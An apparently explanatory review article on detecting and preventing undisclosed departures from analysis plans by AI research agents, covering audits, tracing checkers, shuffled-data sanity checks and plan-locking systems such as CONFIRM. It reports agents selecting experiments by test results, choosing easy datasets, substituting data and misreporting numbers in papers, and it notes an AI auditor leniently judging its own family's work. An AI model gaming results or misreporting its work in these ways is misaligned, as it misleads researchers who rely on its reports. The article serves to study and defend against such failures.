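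A much more important deviation was that Kassis retried failed calls to the model more often than the plan allowed. On the largest set of questions, 335 of the 1,200 first attempts failed with the one-line prompt, compared with 14 with the profile. After the retries, accuracy was almost the same, at 71.4 per cent with the one-line prompt and 72.2 per cent with the profile. If every failed first attempt counts as wrong, the figures are 54.0 and 71.6 per cent. The figures after retries show whether profiles make answers more accurate, while the others show how often a user gets a correct answer on the first try. Other long prompts reduced the failures just as well, so the profession described in the profile was not the reason. Without a record of the failed calls, readers would have seen only the figures after retries.

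Kassis acknowledges that the list of deviations from the plan has limits. The plan was a file on a local computer, timestamped about 35 minutes before the first main run and added to version control only the next morning. This is weaker evidence than a public preregistration. The saved records include the model's name but not its exact version, so someone repeating the study could unknowingly test a different one. Kassis also did not release the marking code, raw outputs or transcripts. Readers can use Kassis's own calculations to weigh the deviations on the list, but they cannot find any that it omits.

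## Detecting and measuring departures

Kassis listed deviations voluntarily, but checkers usually have to find them, and how many they find depends largely on what they can see. With the report alone, they can test only its consistency. With the code and execution log, they can compare the report with what the agent did. With access to the agent, they can change the data or the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

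### The paper alone, or with its logs and code

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues measured how much the extra evidence helps. In a 2025 preprint, they tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code. The systems had to write programs that classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a string has exactly three triangles. The researchers looked for four failures.

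A system could make its results look better by choosing easy datasets. When offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, whichever datasets those were, in 82 per cent of the 945 runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the prompt included the best known score for each dataset. The share of easy datasets among its choices then rose from 18 to 47 per cent.

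Another possible failure was data leakage, in which a system uses the test answers while building its program. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so a program built without the test answers could get only about 80 or 70 per cent right. They found no leakage in 20 runs of each system, but in two runs of Agent Laboratory and five of The AI Scientist v2, the system had used only part of the supplied data or had generated its own dataset. All five of those AI Scientist runs reported scores above the limit, including three of 100 per cent. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the change of data, and the AI Scientist papers sometimes didn't either.

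The researchers also checked whether the systems would report only a favourable measure. They supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently chose the measure with the higher score. With one ordering of the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure was lower. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of 40 runs, which departs from the instructions even if it doesn't make the results look better.

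The clearest fault was selection by test result. Each system produces several candidate experiments and scores them to decide which to pursue. The researchers assembled sets of five candidates, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, then reversed the test results so that the top-ranked candidate had the worst test result. A system that did not use test results would have chosen as before. Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 78.5 per cent of trials before the reversal and 43.5 per cent after it, while The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. This is much like fitting eight models to the tutoring data and presenting the one with p = 0.03.

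Shah and colleagues then asked a language model, a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these failures in finished projects. For each failure, the model judged 200 projects, half of which contained that failure, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives its accuracy and the percentage of sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Failure | Accuracy: paper alone | Accuracy: paper, logs and code | Wrongly flagged: paper alone | Wrongly flagged: paper, logs and code |
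|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 | 52 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 56 | 22 |
| Favourable metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 | 44 | 29 |
| Selection by test result | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25 | 27 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 | 44 | 30 |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. A human expert might have done better, but no reader could find discarded experiments that the paper doesn't mention.

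An accuracy of 74 per cent is a real improvement, but the model would still be hard to use because most analyses presumably don't contain a given failure. Suppose 10 projects in 100 do. At the overall rates, the model would correctly flag about 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. A journal could use such a tool to decide which papers to examine closely, but not which to reject. The researchers inserted many of the failures by hand because data leakage and misused metrics seldom or never occurred naturally. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

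Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces the opening of an article in *Science* on the study, which Shah presented at a research integrity conference on 6 May 2026. A translation of the full article in the Chinese journal 科技导报 gives the accuracy with complete logs as about 80 per cent, which matches the figure for data leakage, not the overall 74 per cent. The article also reports that the systems sometimes invented a dataset when data was lost between components, and justified this in their logs as a way to speed up training. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* makes a more serious claim, that agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, but the preprint describes substituted data, not invented results. None of the coverage includes a count of how often the systems made up data. The best available figure is the preprint's seven runs, some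 of which only used part of the real data.

### Tracing each number to its source

A checker with the agent's files can also check each number in a report against them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write a follow-up to each of 15 science papers, in directions scientists had proposed. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs. It failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the paper reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

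*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the integrity judgments to see what had gone wrong, and the failures seldom looked like fraud. The judge found that the code did not match the paper in 52 per cent of cases, that numbers were not traceable in 38 per cent, and that the work did not follow the method stated in advance in 27 per cent. It found results typed directly into the code in only 1 per cent. A typical failing paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

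The researchers also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but the papers misdescribed them. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. The other six did not appear in the files, though the agent could have calculated them without saving them. After adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but misdescribed.

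The tutoring report has the same fault. Its p-value of 0.03 is in the log, but it comes from a comparison involving pupils who attended tutoring, and the question was about pupils who were offered it. Searching the agent's files for "0.03" would find the number and wrongly suggest that the report's claim was supported. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, this kind of search accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers.

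They therefore wrote a stricter checker in ordinary code. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers (for 0.4583, values from 0.4573 to 0.4593) and certifies the original only if it matches better than all ten. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed. However, it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also fine, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong.

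Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the human labellers, recognised 95 per cent of the correctly attributed numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the code accepted 7. On the claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both Claude and the code accepted were correct, which is a good reason to use them together.

Whether the checker would catch the tutoring agent depends on how the agent labelled its output. The label "effect_attended" would not match a sentence about pupils offered tutoring very well, but "tutoring_effect" could match it closely. A record made while the agent works avoids some of this guesswork. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. The agents reliably checked one another's work when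 they ran the code.

### What an AI auditor accepts

An AI auditor can consider the choice of method as well as the numbers. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read each run's full log and gave one of four verdicts, from compliant to noncompliant. It also scored the analysis from 0 to 10 on 13 criteria, according to the article, although the printed prompt lists 12. One criterion was estimand alignment, where 0 meant a wrong or missing estimand and 10 meant a correct, explicitly defined one. If the auditor couldn't find the results claimed in the report, it had to give zero on every criterion.

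In all, 3,303 runs passed, or 67 per cent. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder 480B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21 | 8 | 13 | 31 | 21 |
| Neutral | 29 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Convinced | 21 | 3 | 17 | 31 | 22 |
| Confirmation-seeking | 39 | 41 | 33 | 82 | 53 |
| Strongest confirmation-seeking | 32 | 48 | 57 | 84 | 57 |
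| All prompts | 28 | 18 | 26 | 48 | 34 |

The failure rate rose from 23 per cent under the neutral prompt to 57 per cent under the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt. The auditor flagged searches through specifications, overclaimed conclusions and wrong estimands much more often in failed runs. Removing the failed runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

Suppose, for example, that a dataset allows 20 sound analyses, of which five support the hypothesis. An agent that picks one at random reports support a quarter of the time. An agent that runs all 20 and picks one that supports the hypothesis reports support every time. Because the chosen analysis is sound, an auditor checking whether the method is valid has no reason to reject it. The bias comes from how the agent chose the analysis. A log would show the search, but none of the auditor's printed criteria covers how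 many specifications the agent tried. The auditor had a fixed estimand to compare with each analysis, but not a complete plan naming the one test to run.

Some of the rise may also have causes other than bad analysis. The confirmation-seeking prompts included an instruction to use one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, while the auditor's criteria called for two-sided p-values. An agent could therefore have lost marks for following its prompt. And if the transcripts included the prompts, the auditor could have recognised a confirmation-seeking run before reading the analysis.

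Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that how best to evaluate such auditors is an open question. They found that their own auditor sometimes missed one kind of mistake. In just under 1 per cent of analyses, the agent got the direction backwards, for instance by reporting support for a prediction when the estimate was in the opposite direction. A few lines of ordinary code corrected these errors by comparing the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

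### An auditor from the same family

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and it failed its own runs least often, at 18 per cent overall and 5 per cent under the neutral prompt. It may have been the best analyst, but a model that audits its own work, or that of a closely related model, is also likely to accept choices it would have made itself. In the eye study, for example, Claude repeatedly wrote the inequality that dropped 184 eyes, and an auditor that would have written the same line is less likely to question it. Nobody checked the auditor's verdicts against an independent standard, so the failure rates can't distinguish better analysis from shared blind spots.

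*Into the Unknown* has the same overlap, since GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the most passes, 11 out of 15. But GPT-6 Astra probably didn't lead just because it favoured itself, since here some independent evidence supports that lead. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it also ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest. Their checker, which uses no language model, certified 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, compared with 8 to 17 per cent for seven of the other agents.

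Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and the two judges gave the same verdict on only 22. Yet each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again. Repeating an audit with the same model is therefore a poor test of whether its verdict is right. Using a second model is a better test, although both could make the same mistake. The Claude judge also ran in different software with different access to files, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

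### Expert analyses as the standard

Another approach is to use expert analyses as a benchmark. In 2024, Gu and colleagues released BLADE, which does this for open-ended research questions. According to Zhang and Coston, it compares an agent's choice of variables, transformations and statistical models with those of experts. This was an early attempt to grade the choices in an analysis as well as the final answer.

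Comparing an agent's choices with those of experts is limited as a test of faithfulness because experts disagree. The 29 teams in the red-card study used 21 different combinations of covariates, so an agent that used another combination might still have chosen well. An agent can also match the experts without answering its researcher's question. If every expert took "Did the programme work?" to be about the effect of attending, the tutoring agent would score well even though its researcher had asked about the effect of being offered tutoring. Even when an agent chooses suitable variables and a suitable model, its report may describe them inaccurately.

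StatFormBench tests something narrower. Zhang and Coston describe it as testing whether language models can classify the type of statistical task and identify the relevant variables. For the tutoring question, a good answer would be a comparison of two groups, using the offer and the maths score. That could expose an agent that chose attendance instead of the offer, which is useful because the agent makes that mistake before writing any code. But an agent could get all of this right and still analyse only three of the six years.

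A benchmark can avoid relying on experts by planting the answer. *SleuthBench* (2026) edits public tables to create a known statistical pattern, checks that the pattern is there, and asks agents about it. One of its 17 templates corrupts some values of the outcome and adds a column that marks the affected rows, so an agent that never looks at that column is likely to miss the problem. The benchmark can also pair the same table with differently framed questions to separate the effect of the wording from that of the data. Scoring only the answer would still give full credit to an agent that reached it by an invalid method. A researcher with a new question also has no planted answer to compare with the agent's.

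### Rerunning with altered data or prompts

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, create a version of the researcher's data in which the answer is known. They shuffle each column separately, which keeps every value but breaks any connection between the columns. An agent that still finds a relationship is responding to something other than the data.

In April 2026 they applied this to 11 BLADE datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. The researchers also made five kinds of change that should not affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant variables, replacing the column names with generic ones, scrambling the names, stating a firm belief that the answer was yes, and stating a firm belief that it was no. Twenty runs of each gave 100 answers on the real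 data and 100 on the shuffled data.

They then made two checks. The "Yes" check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The overlap check compares the distributions of the two sets of answers by calculating

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

where f_real(x) and f_shuffled(x) are the densities of the answers at each point x on the scale. The result is 0 if the two sets never coincide and 1 if they are identical. To take an invented case with three broad bands, suppose the answers on the real data are 10 per cent low, 30 per cent middling and 60 per cent high, and those on the shuffled data are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The smaller figure in each band is 10, 20 and 10, so the overlap is 0.40. Rewolinski and colleagues required less than 0.20.

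Five datasets passed both checks, including the red-card data, and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on schools in California, had an average answer of 55.8 and an overlap of 0.28. The agent leaned towards yes, but its answers were too similar to those it gave on noise.

According to the paper, an affirmative conclusion was poorly supported in six of the 11 datasets, but the agent gave a misleading yes on average in only one of them, the schools dataset. In the other five, which failed both checks, its average answer was already no. That was probably right for at least two of them, where the simulations suggest that the relationship runs opposite to the one in the question. A single run on any of the five could still have produced a misleading yes. Asking the agent how confident it was would not have helped much, because its stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its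 conclusions were.

These tests are good at catching an agent that reads a pattern into noise or is swayed by a leading question, but they don't check whether the analysis answers the researcher's question. The tutoring agent could easily pass both, because it would keep finding that attenders score higher in the real data, and the difference would disappear in the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues note the general problem that an agent can reach a stable but biased conclusion.

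A checker could adapt the method to look for a particular departure. To test whether the tutoring agent's code used all six years, the checker could add 50 points to the score of every pupil who had an offer in the last three years, then run the saved code again. If the estimate didn't change, the code left those pupils out. This takes one run instead of 200, but the checker has to suspect the omission first.

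Altered data can also show whether an agent notices that something is wrong. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) gave agents biology tasks with corrupted inputs or decoy files, and searched the agents' code for the decoys' names to see whether the agents had used them. In one task the agent spotted the corruption and stopped. In another, on cystic fibrosis, the agent carried on and produced incorrect results even though the sample descriptions were scrambled and contradicted the prompt.

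### Scoring the tutoring analysis

None of these methods gives an overall score for faithfulness, and the obvious one, the share of items that match, works badly. The tutoring analysis shows why. The scoring below is an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

| Item | Question and plan | Agent's analysis | Match | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of the offer on all pupils offered tutoring | Effect among pupils who attended | 0% | No |
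| Data | 12,000 pupils | 5,400 pupils | 45% | No |
| Tests | One declared | Eight run | 12.5% (1 in 8) | No |

The average match is 19 per cent, which is suitably low. But a second agent might use all 12,000 pupils and run one test, departing from the plan only by estimating the effect of attending rather than the effect of the offer. It could do this by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of pupils with an offer who attended, assuming the offer makes no difference to those who stay away. Its scores are 0, 100 and 100, for an average of 67 per cent. A third agent might estimate the effect of the offer on all 12,000 pupils and report the planned test first, then add seven models clearly marked as unplanned. It scores 100, 100 and 12.5, for an average of 71 per cent. The second and third agents have almost the same average, even though only the third has answered the researcher's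 question.

Adding items to the checklist makes the problem worse. If it had 17 more entries on matters such as file formats and software versions, and the second agent met them all, its average would rise to 95 per cent. Giving the estimand more weight helps only partly, because even if the estimand counted for half the total, the second agent would score 50 per cent for a correct answer to a different question.

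A high average score can hide failures on individual criteria. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4 per cent of the integrity criteria on average, but only 4 of its 15 papers met them all. Lee and colleagues therefore use strict grading, in which one failed criterion fails the paper, as their main measure, and also report a lenient version that requires 90 per cent. Under strict grading, good marks elsewhere can't make up for a changed estimand, but a paper also fails if it claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. The lenient version would pass that paper, but it could also pass one with a changed estimand.

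It seems better to treat the estimand as a pass/fail condition and report the other items separately. If the estimand has changed without the researcher's agreement, the analysis doesn't answer the stated question, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the data coverage and the number of tests help a reader judge how far to trust the answer.

The 45 per cent coverage figure partly repeats the change of estimand. If each year had 2,000 pupils, dropping three years removed 6,000, and restricting the rest to attenders and pupils without an offer removed another 600. Coverage also doesn't show which pupils are missing. Losing half of all pupils at random would make the estimate less precise, but losing only those who scored zero could bias it, even if they were 2 per cent of the total. Running eight tests is a problem only if the reader doesn't know about them or the agent chose among them by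 their results.

Disclosure therefore needs a separate score. The tutoring agent scores 0 out of 3 because it explained none of its three departures. An agent that made the same departures and explained each one would score 3 out of 3, but its match figures would be the same.

Combining the two scores would hide this difference. Suppose a checklist has four equally weighted items and gives half a mark for a disclosed departure. An agent that departs from the plan on all four items and discloses this scores 2 out of 4, as does an agent that follows the plan on two items and conceals its departures on the other two. Only the second report misleads readers, who would think the agent followed the plan on all four items.

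The disclosure score also depends on how thoroughly the checker searches for departures. If a report lists two departures and the checker finds no others, the score is 2 out of 2. If the checker then finds two more in the execution log, the score falls to 2 out of 4, although the report hasn't changed. Anyone reporting a disclosure score should therefore list the records the checker examined.

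## Holding an analysis to its plan

Finding a departure from the plan after the analysis is done takes good records, time and a checker who knows where to look. A researcher can avoid some of that work with software that stops the agent from changing the plan once results exist, and from reporting a result that fixed code has not checked. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for brain-imaging research.

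### From a question to a locked plan

CONFIRM starts from a question in words, such as whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. A language model turns the question into an analysis plan in a fixed format that software can read. The plan has six parts:

C = (θ, D_disc, D_rep, Z, M₀, G).

Here θ is the estimand, including the outcome, the groups or predictor to compare, and the expected direction. D_disc is the dataset for the first test, and D_rep is an independent dataset for repeating it. Z is the list of covariates, M₀ is the number of tests the agent declares, and G is the set of pass marks for the gates. In the hippocampus example, the plan is to compare hippocampal volume in people with and without dementia, adjusting for age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner. The expected result is a smaller volume in people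 with dementia. One collection of scans is for the first test and another is for the repeat, and the agent declares one test.

Before any code reads the outcome data, software checks that the plan has every required field, then locks it and calculates its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one character of the plan would change the hash, so an edit can't pass unnoticed.

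Fixed scripts then fit the models. The language model only describes the finished record in words, and another check discards any number in its draft that differs from the record. Because the agent doesn't write the analysis code, it can't add an excluded variable or type the wrong inequality, as agents did in the eye study. A mistake in the fixed scripts would affect every analysis that uses them, but people would have to find and correct it only once.

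A lock on a study's files may not cover its preregistration. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents running a year of experiments they can't undo, used software that would not start the main run unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes. Those files included the code and configuration, but not the preregistration documents. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents only afterwards, from a saved version that predated the run.

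### Five gates

The gates are ordinary code, so the same plan and results always produce the same verdict. Before seeing any results, the researcher chooses one of three reporting standards, Screen, Replicate or Full, each of which requires a different set of gates.

| Gate | A claim passes if | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | It stays significant after correction for every test tried | All three |
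| Measured confounds | The covariates include every recorded site, scanner, field-strength or software variable that is related to the predictor | All three |
| Independent replication | Each replication dataset also shows a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the predicted direction | Replicate, Full |
| Power | The design has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest effect (by default, 0.3 standard deviations) | Full |
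| Analytic stability | At least 60 per cent of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree | Full |

If a claim fails a required gate, or the information for that gate is missing, CONFIRM withholds the claim and records why.

The first gate has to establish how many tests the agent ran. It uses

M_eff = max(M₀, M_history, M_observed),

where M₀ is the number declared in the plan, M_history is the number in the agent's log, and M_observed is the number of outcomes or brain regions that the code actually tested. For a claim about a single measure, the p-value must be no higher than 0.05 / M_eff. Because the rule takes the largest of the three counts, an agent gains nothing by declaring one test and running many.

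The tutoring plan listed one test, but the log contains eight. The effective number of tests (M_eff) is therefore 8, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The agent's p-value of 0.03 is above that threshold, so the result is not statistically significant.

Dividing the threshold by eight is stricter than necessary for overlapping models like these, and it makes real effects harder to find. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 53 per cent chance at 0.00625. The rule also depends on a complete log. If the agent ran five more models in a separate session, or the researcher tried some in another program, M_history would be too low. CONFIRM withholds claims when the search history is unknown, but an incomplete history can look complete.

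If the plan had been correct, the lock would have helped the tutoring researcher before any gate did. The fixed code would have compared all pupils who had an offer with all those who did not, using the full six years, so the agent would not have had eight results to choose from.

The gates can also conflict. The stability gate's default set has 24 alternative analyses, half of which leave out the scanning site. If an effect becomes significant only after adjustment for site, at most 12 of the 24 (50 per cent) can agree with it, so CONFIRM will withhold it under the Full standard, even though the confound gate may have required that adjustment.

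### Flawed claims and published ones

To test the system, Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims that code can test on existing brain scans. They designed 150 of the claims as controls, each with a deliberate flaw. In 42 of these, the groups came mostly from different scanning sites. Another 42 were based on a significant result picked from many tests, 42 had randomly shuffled diagnoses, 21 had too few participants, and 3 concerned effects that fail to replicate.

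They compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report, all given the same evidence. The first was a simple filter that accepts any claim with p < 0.05 in the predicted direction in every dataset. The second was a fixed rule adapted from a system called VERITAS. The other two used GPT-5.5, either as a single judge or as a panel of three reviewers adapted from a system called NeuroClaw. The table shows the percentage of claims each method accepted.

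| Method | Flawed controls (150) | Claims the literature supports (31) | Claims it does not support (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 28 | 52 | 13 |
| Rule from VERITAS | 38 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 29 | 55 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 panel | 23 | 48 | 13 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3 | 61 | 40 |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1 | 48 | 13 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0 | 48 | 13 |

In their summary of these results, Wei and colleagues say that the method wrongly supported at most 3 per cent of controls, compared with 23 to 38 per cent for the other methods, and recovered up to 61 per cent of the claims that the literature supports. Only the Screen standard reached 61 per cent, and it also accepted 40 per cent of the claims that the literature does not support. On published claims, the Full standard did about as well as the simple filter.

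CONFIRM's advantage on the controls comes almost entirely from the site-confounded ones. The published percentages imply that, among the other 108 controls, three of the four rival methods each wrongly supported only one or two, while Screen supported four or five. Catching confounded claims is still valuable, because the GPT-5.5 judge accepted nearly all of them even though its evidence showed that site and group were related. When Wei and colleagues removed the confound gate from the Full standard, wrong support for the controls rose by 24 percentage points. Removing the correction for multiple tests changed nothing, because other gates caught the same claims.

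The controls are also an easy test, because Wei and colleagues designed them to break the rules that the gates enforce. They show that the gates work as intended, but the gates would miss a confound that nobody recorded.

The tutoring researcher has only one dataset, so the analysis could not meet the Replicate or Full standards. Only the correction for multiple tests and a gate that checks for confounding by brain scanner would remain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other fields would need their own gates. A gate for the tutoring study might check whether pupils with and without an offer had similar maths scores before the programme.

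### How many true findings the gates withhold

On a larger set of 51 literature-supported claims, which includes patterns across the whole brain, the Full standard withheld 59 per cent. Wei and colleagues defend this by pointing out that 87 per cent of the withheld claims failed to replicate in the second dataset. That is reasonable, but real effects also fail to replicate by chance. If an effect is real and each of two datasets has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. The share of supported claims that passed also depended on the assumed effect size, falling from 41 to 14 per cent when the power gate was set for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.3.

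It is not known how many of the withheld claims were true. Only 96 of the 489 claims have a literature label, and a finding can have support in the literature and still be false. Two language models assessed the published evidence for each claim, a third acted as arbitrator, and experts settled the final label. All three models agreed on only 44 of the 96. The table's figure of 13 per cent for unsupported claims is based on two claims out of 15, with a margin of error from 2 to 40 per cent.

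A test on held-back data does not rely on the labels. CONFIRM wrote and ran 289 plans of its own, and 74 of them were confirmed under the Full standard. Wei and colleagues reran 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones on data not used for the first verdict. Sixteen of the confirmed claims (25 per cent) and five of the withheld ones (3 per cent) passed every gate. The verdicts are clearly informative, but "confirmed" is a strong word for a claim with a one-in-four chance of passing again. Small samples explain much of the shortfall, since 22 of the 65 failed only the power gate.

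### A mistake in the plan

If the language model mistranslates the question, locking the plan preserves the mistake. Suppose the tutoring plan names attendance, rather than the offer of tutoring, as the predictor. The plan has every required field, the hash matches, and the fixed code runs the plan exactly. The result could pass every gate and still answer a question the researcher didn't ask.

NeuroClaimBench can't show how often a plan fails to match its question, because Wei and colleagues checked the plans beforehand, corrected some that didn't match, and excluded 40 ambiguous items. The child-welfare tests by Zhang and Coston suggest that the risk of a mismatch is considerable when the request doesn't specify the target.

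The researcher can read the plan before the software locks it, which is much easier than reading the code because the estimand takes only a few lines. It would probably be safer for the researcher to write down the outcome, comparison and population first, and then compare them with the agent's version. The analysts in the Anthropic trial usually went along with the agent, so a researcher who is only asked to approve the plan could easily do so without checking it.

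### Rules inside the workflow

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Brain Researcher, a collection of tools and rules that a coding agent uses on a brain-imaging researcher's own computer. The researcher's approval is part of the process. A "commitment card", written before the analysis and sealed with a hash, records the question, the allowed alternatives, and the criteria for success and failure. A rule checker tests each tool use the agent proposes before it runs. After the analysis, a "claim card" gives the claim one of six verdicts: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

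A claim is "qualified" if it holds under only some of the allowed analyses, and the card lists which ones. One study tested whether people with schizophrenia differ from other people more in the connections between groups of brain networks than in those within them. Twelve of 24 comparisons favoured the hypothesis. These were all the comparisons that used either of two ordinary measures of correlation, while none that used two other measures favoured it. Averaging all 24 results would have hidden this dependence on the measure.

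In the same study, a general-purpose agent took over the scoring after a server fault and counted any p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the effect ran opposite to the hypothesis. This made support for the hypothesis look almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and outputs. Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of the effect. They also tested the review on 60 prepared cases, in which it accepted none of the 16 invalid claims and blocked none of the five valid ones. But they assembled these cases after adding the new check, and with only 16 invalid claims, the true miss rate could be as high as 19 per cent.

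The measured gains are large, but they concern earlier steps. Across 60 tasks and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the agents' first choice of tool was suitable 93.6 per cent of the time with Brain Researcher and 23.3 per cent without it. On 50 questions that called for evidence, the share of claims backed by a traceable source rose from 4.6 to 22.0 per cent. The agents without Brain Researcher also lacked its list of tools and its database of brain research, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. One of the article's authors helped choose the correct answers for the tool test, so the test may share some vocabulary with the system's own list.

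Neither benchmark measures whether agents kept to a plan. The three studies with outside collaborators used hypotheses from the collaborators' own protocols and did not use sealed commitment cards, so the locking feature still needs a proper test.

### Changing a plan without hiding the change

A common objection to strict plans is that they block justified changes. If the tutoring plan says to enter missing scores as zero, locked code will do so even if the agent objects.

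The usual reply is that researchers can still run other analyses if they label them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that its rules do not prohibit exploration and only make the whole search visible to readers.

When a claim fails in CONFIRM, the verdict on the original plan stands. CONFIRM tells the language model which gate failed, and the model proposes revised plans. Software rejects any revision that changes the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets or the pass marks, or that drops a covariate. The significance threshold becomes stricter with each revision tried. If a revision passes, CONFIRM treats it as exploratory and only then tests it on held-back data.

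In one case, CONFIRM withheld the claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The measurements came from four versions of the image-processing software, and the version used tended to vary with the person's age, so software changes could have caused part of the apparent effect. The language model proposed three revisions, all of which adjusted for the version. The validator rejected one because it also limited the sample to people aged 65 or older, a subgroup that was not on the permitted list. The other two passed on both the original and the held-back data.

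One of those two tested a pattern across six brain regions instead of the size of the ventricles. That is a different estimand, so the researcher should treat its result as the answer to a related question.

Most revisions fail on held-back data. GPT-5.5 revised the 215 claims that the Full standard had withheld and found 70 revisions that passed every gate on the original data, but only 17 per cent of the revisions tested on held-back data passed there. When GPT-5.5 was told only that a claim had failed, and not why, it found 49 revisions, and 7 per cent of those tested passed on held-back data. A researcher who reported the 70 as findings would mostly have been reporting chance results, or effects too weak for the held-back samples to confirm.

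Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a search for ways to predict people's cognitive scores from their brain connections. The agent tried 116 methods, and the best reached a correlation of 0.487 with the real scores. The researcher then froze a related method and tested it on ten repeated splits of the same data, where its median correlation was 0.332. This was still better than the 0.235 of a published method, but well below the best score from the search. (The two methods differed, which may explain part of the drop, and the test used no new participants.)

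Labelling does not fully answer the objection. Entering missing scores as zero is wrong whatever the results show, and it seems excessive to call the corrected analysis exploratory just because the researcher noticed the error late. If nobody has read the outcomes yet, the researcher can lock a new plan. Otherwise, the report can give both results and explain the correction, so that readers can judge whether the reason for it depends on the results.

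### When the researcher can try the instrument first

Locking an analysis plan also fails if the researcher already knows the result. This is a particular danger when a language model produces the data, because anyone can generate a released model's answers before registering a plan. Suppose a researcher wants a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a dietary programme. The researcher can privately try 20 prompts on a current model, find one that gives the desired answer, preregister that prompt and run the study the next day. The registration is genuine and correctly dated, but it doesn't prevent the researcher from choosing the prompt for its result.

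Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering an analysis to be run on a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, deposits the plan with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterward. The plan must include the exact prompts and settings, the definition of a valid answer, the formula for the result, and the rate of invalid answers at which the researcher will move on to the next model. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release.

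They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers assumed humans had written them all, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and no programme had taken place. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

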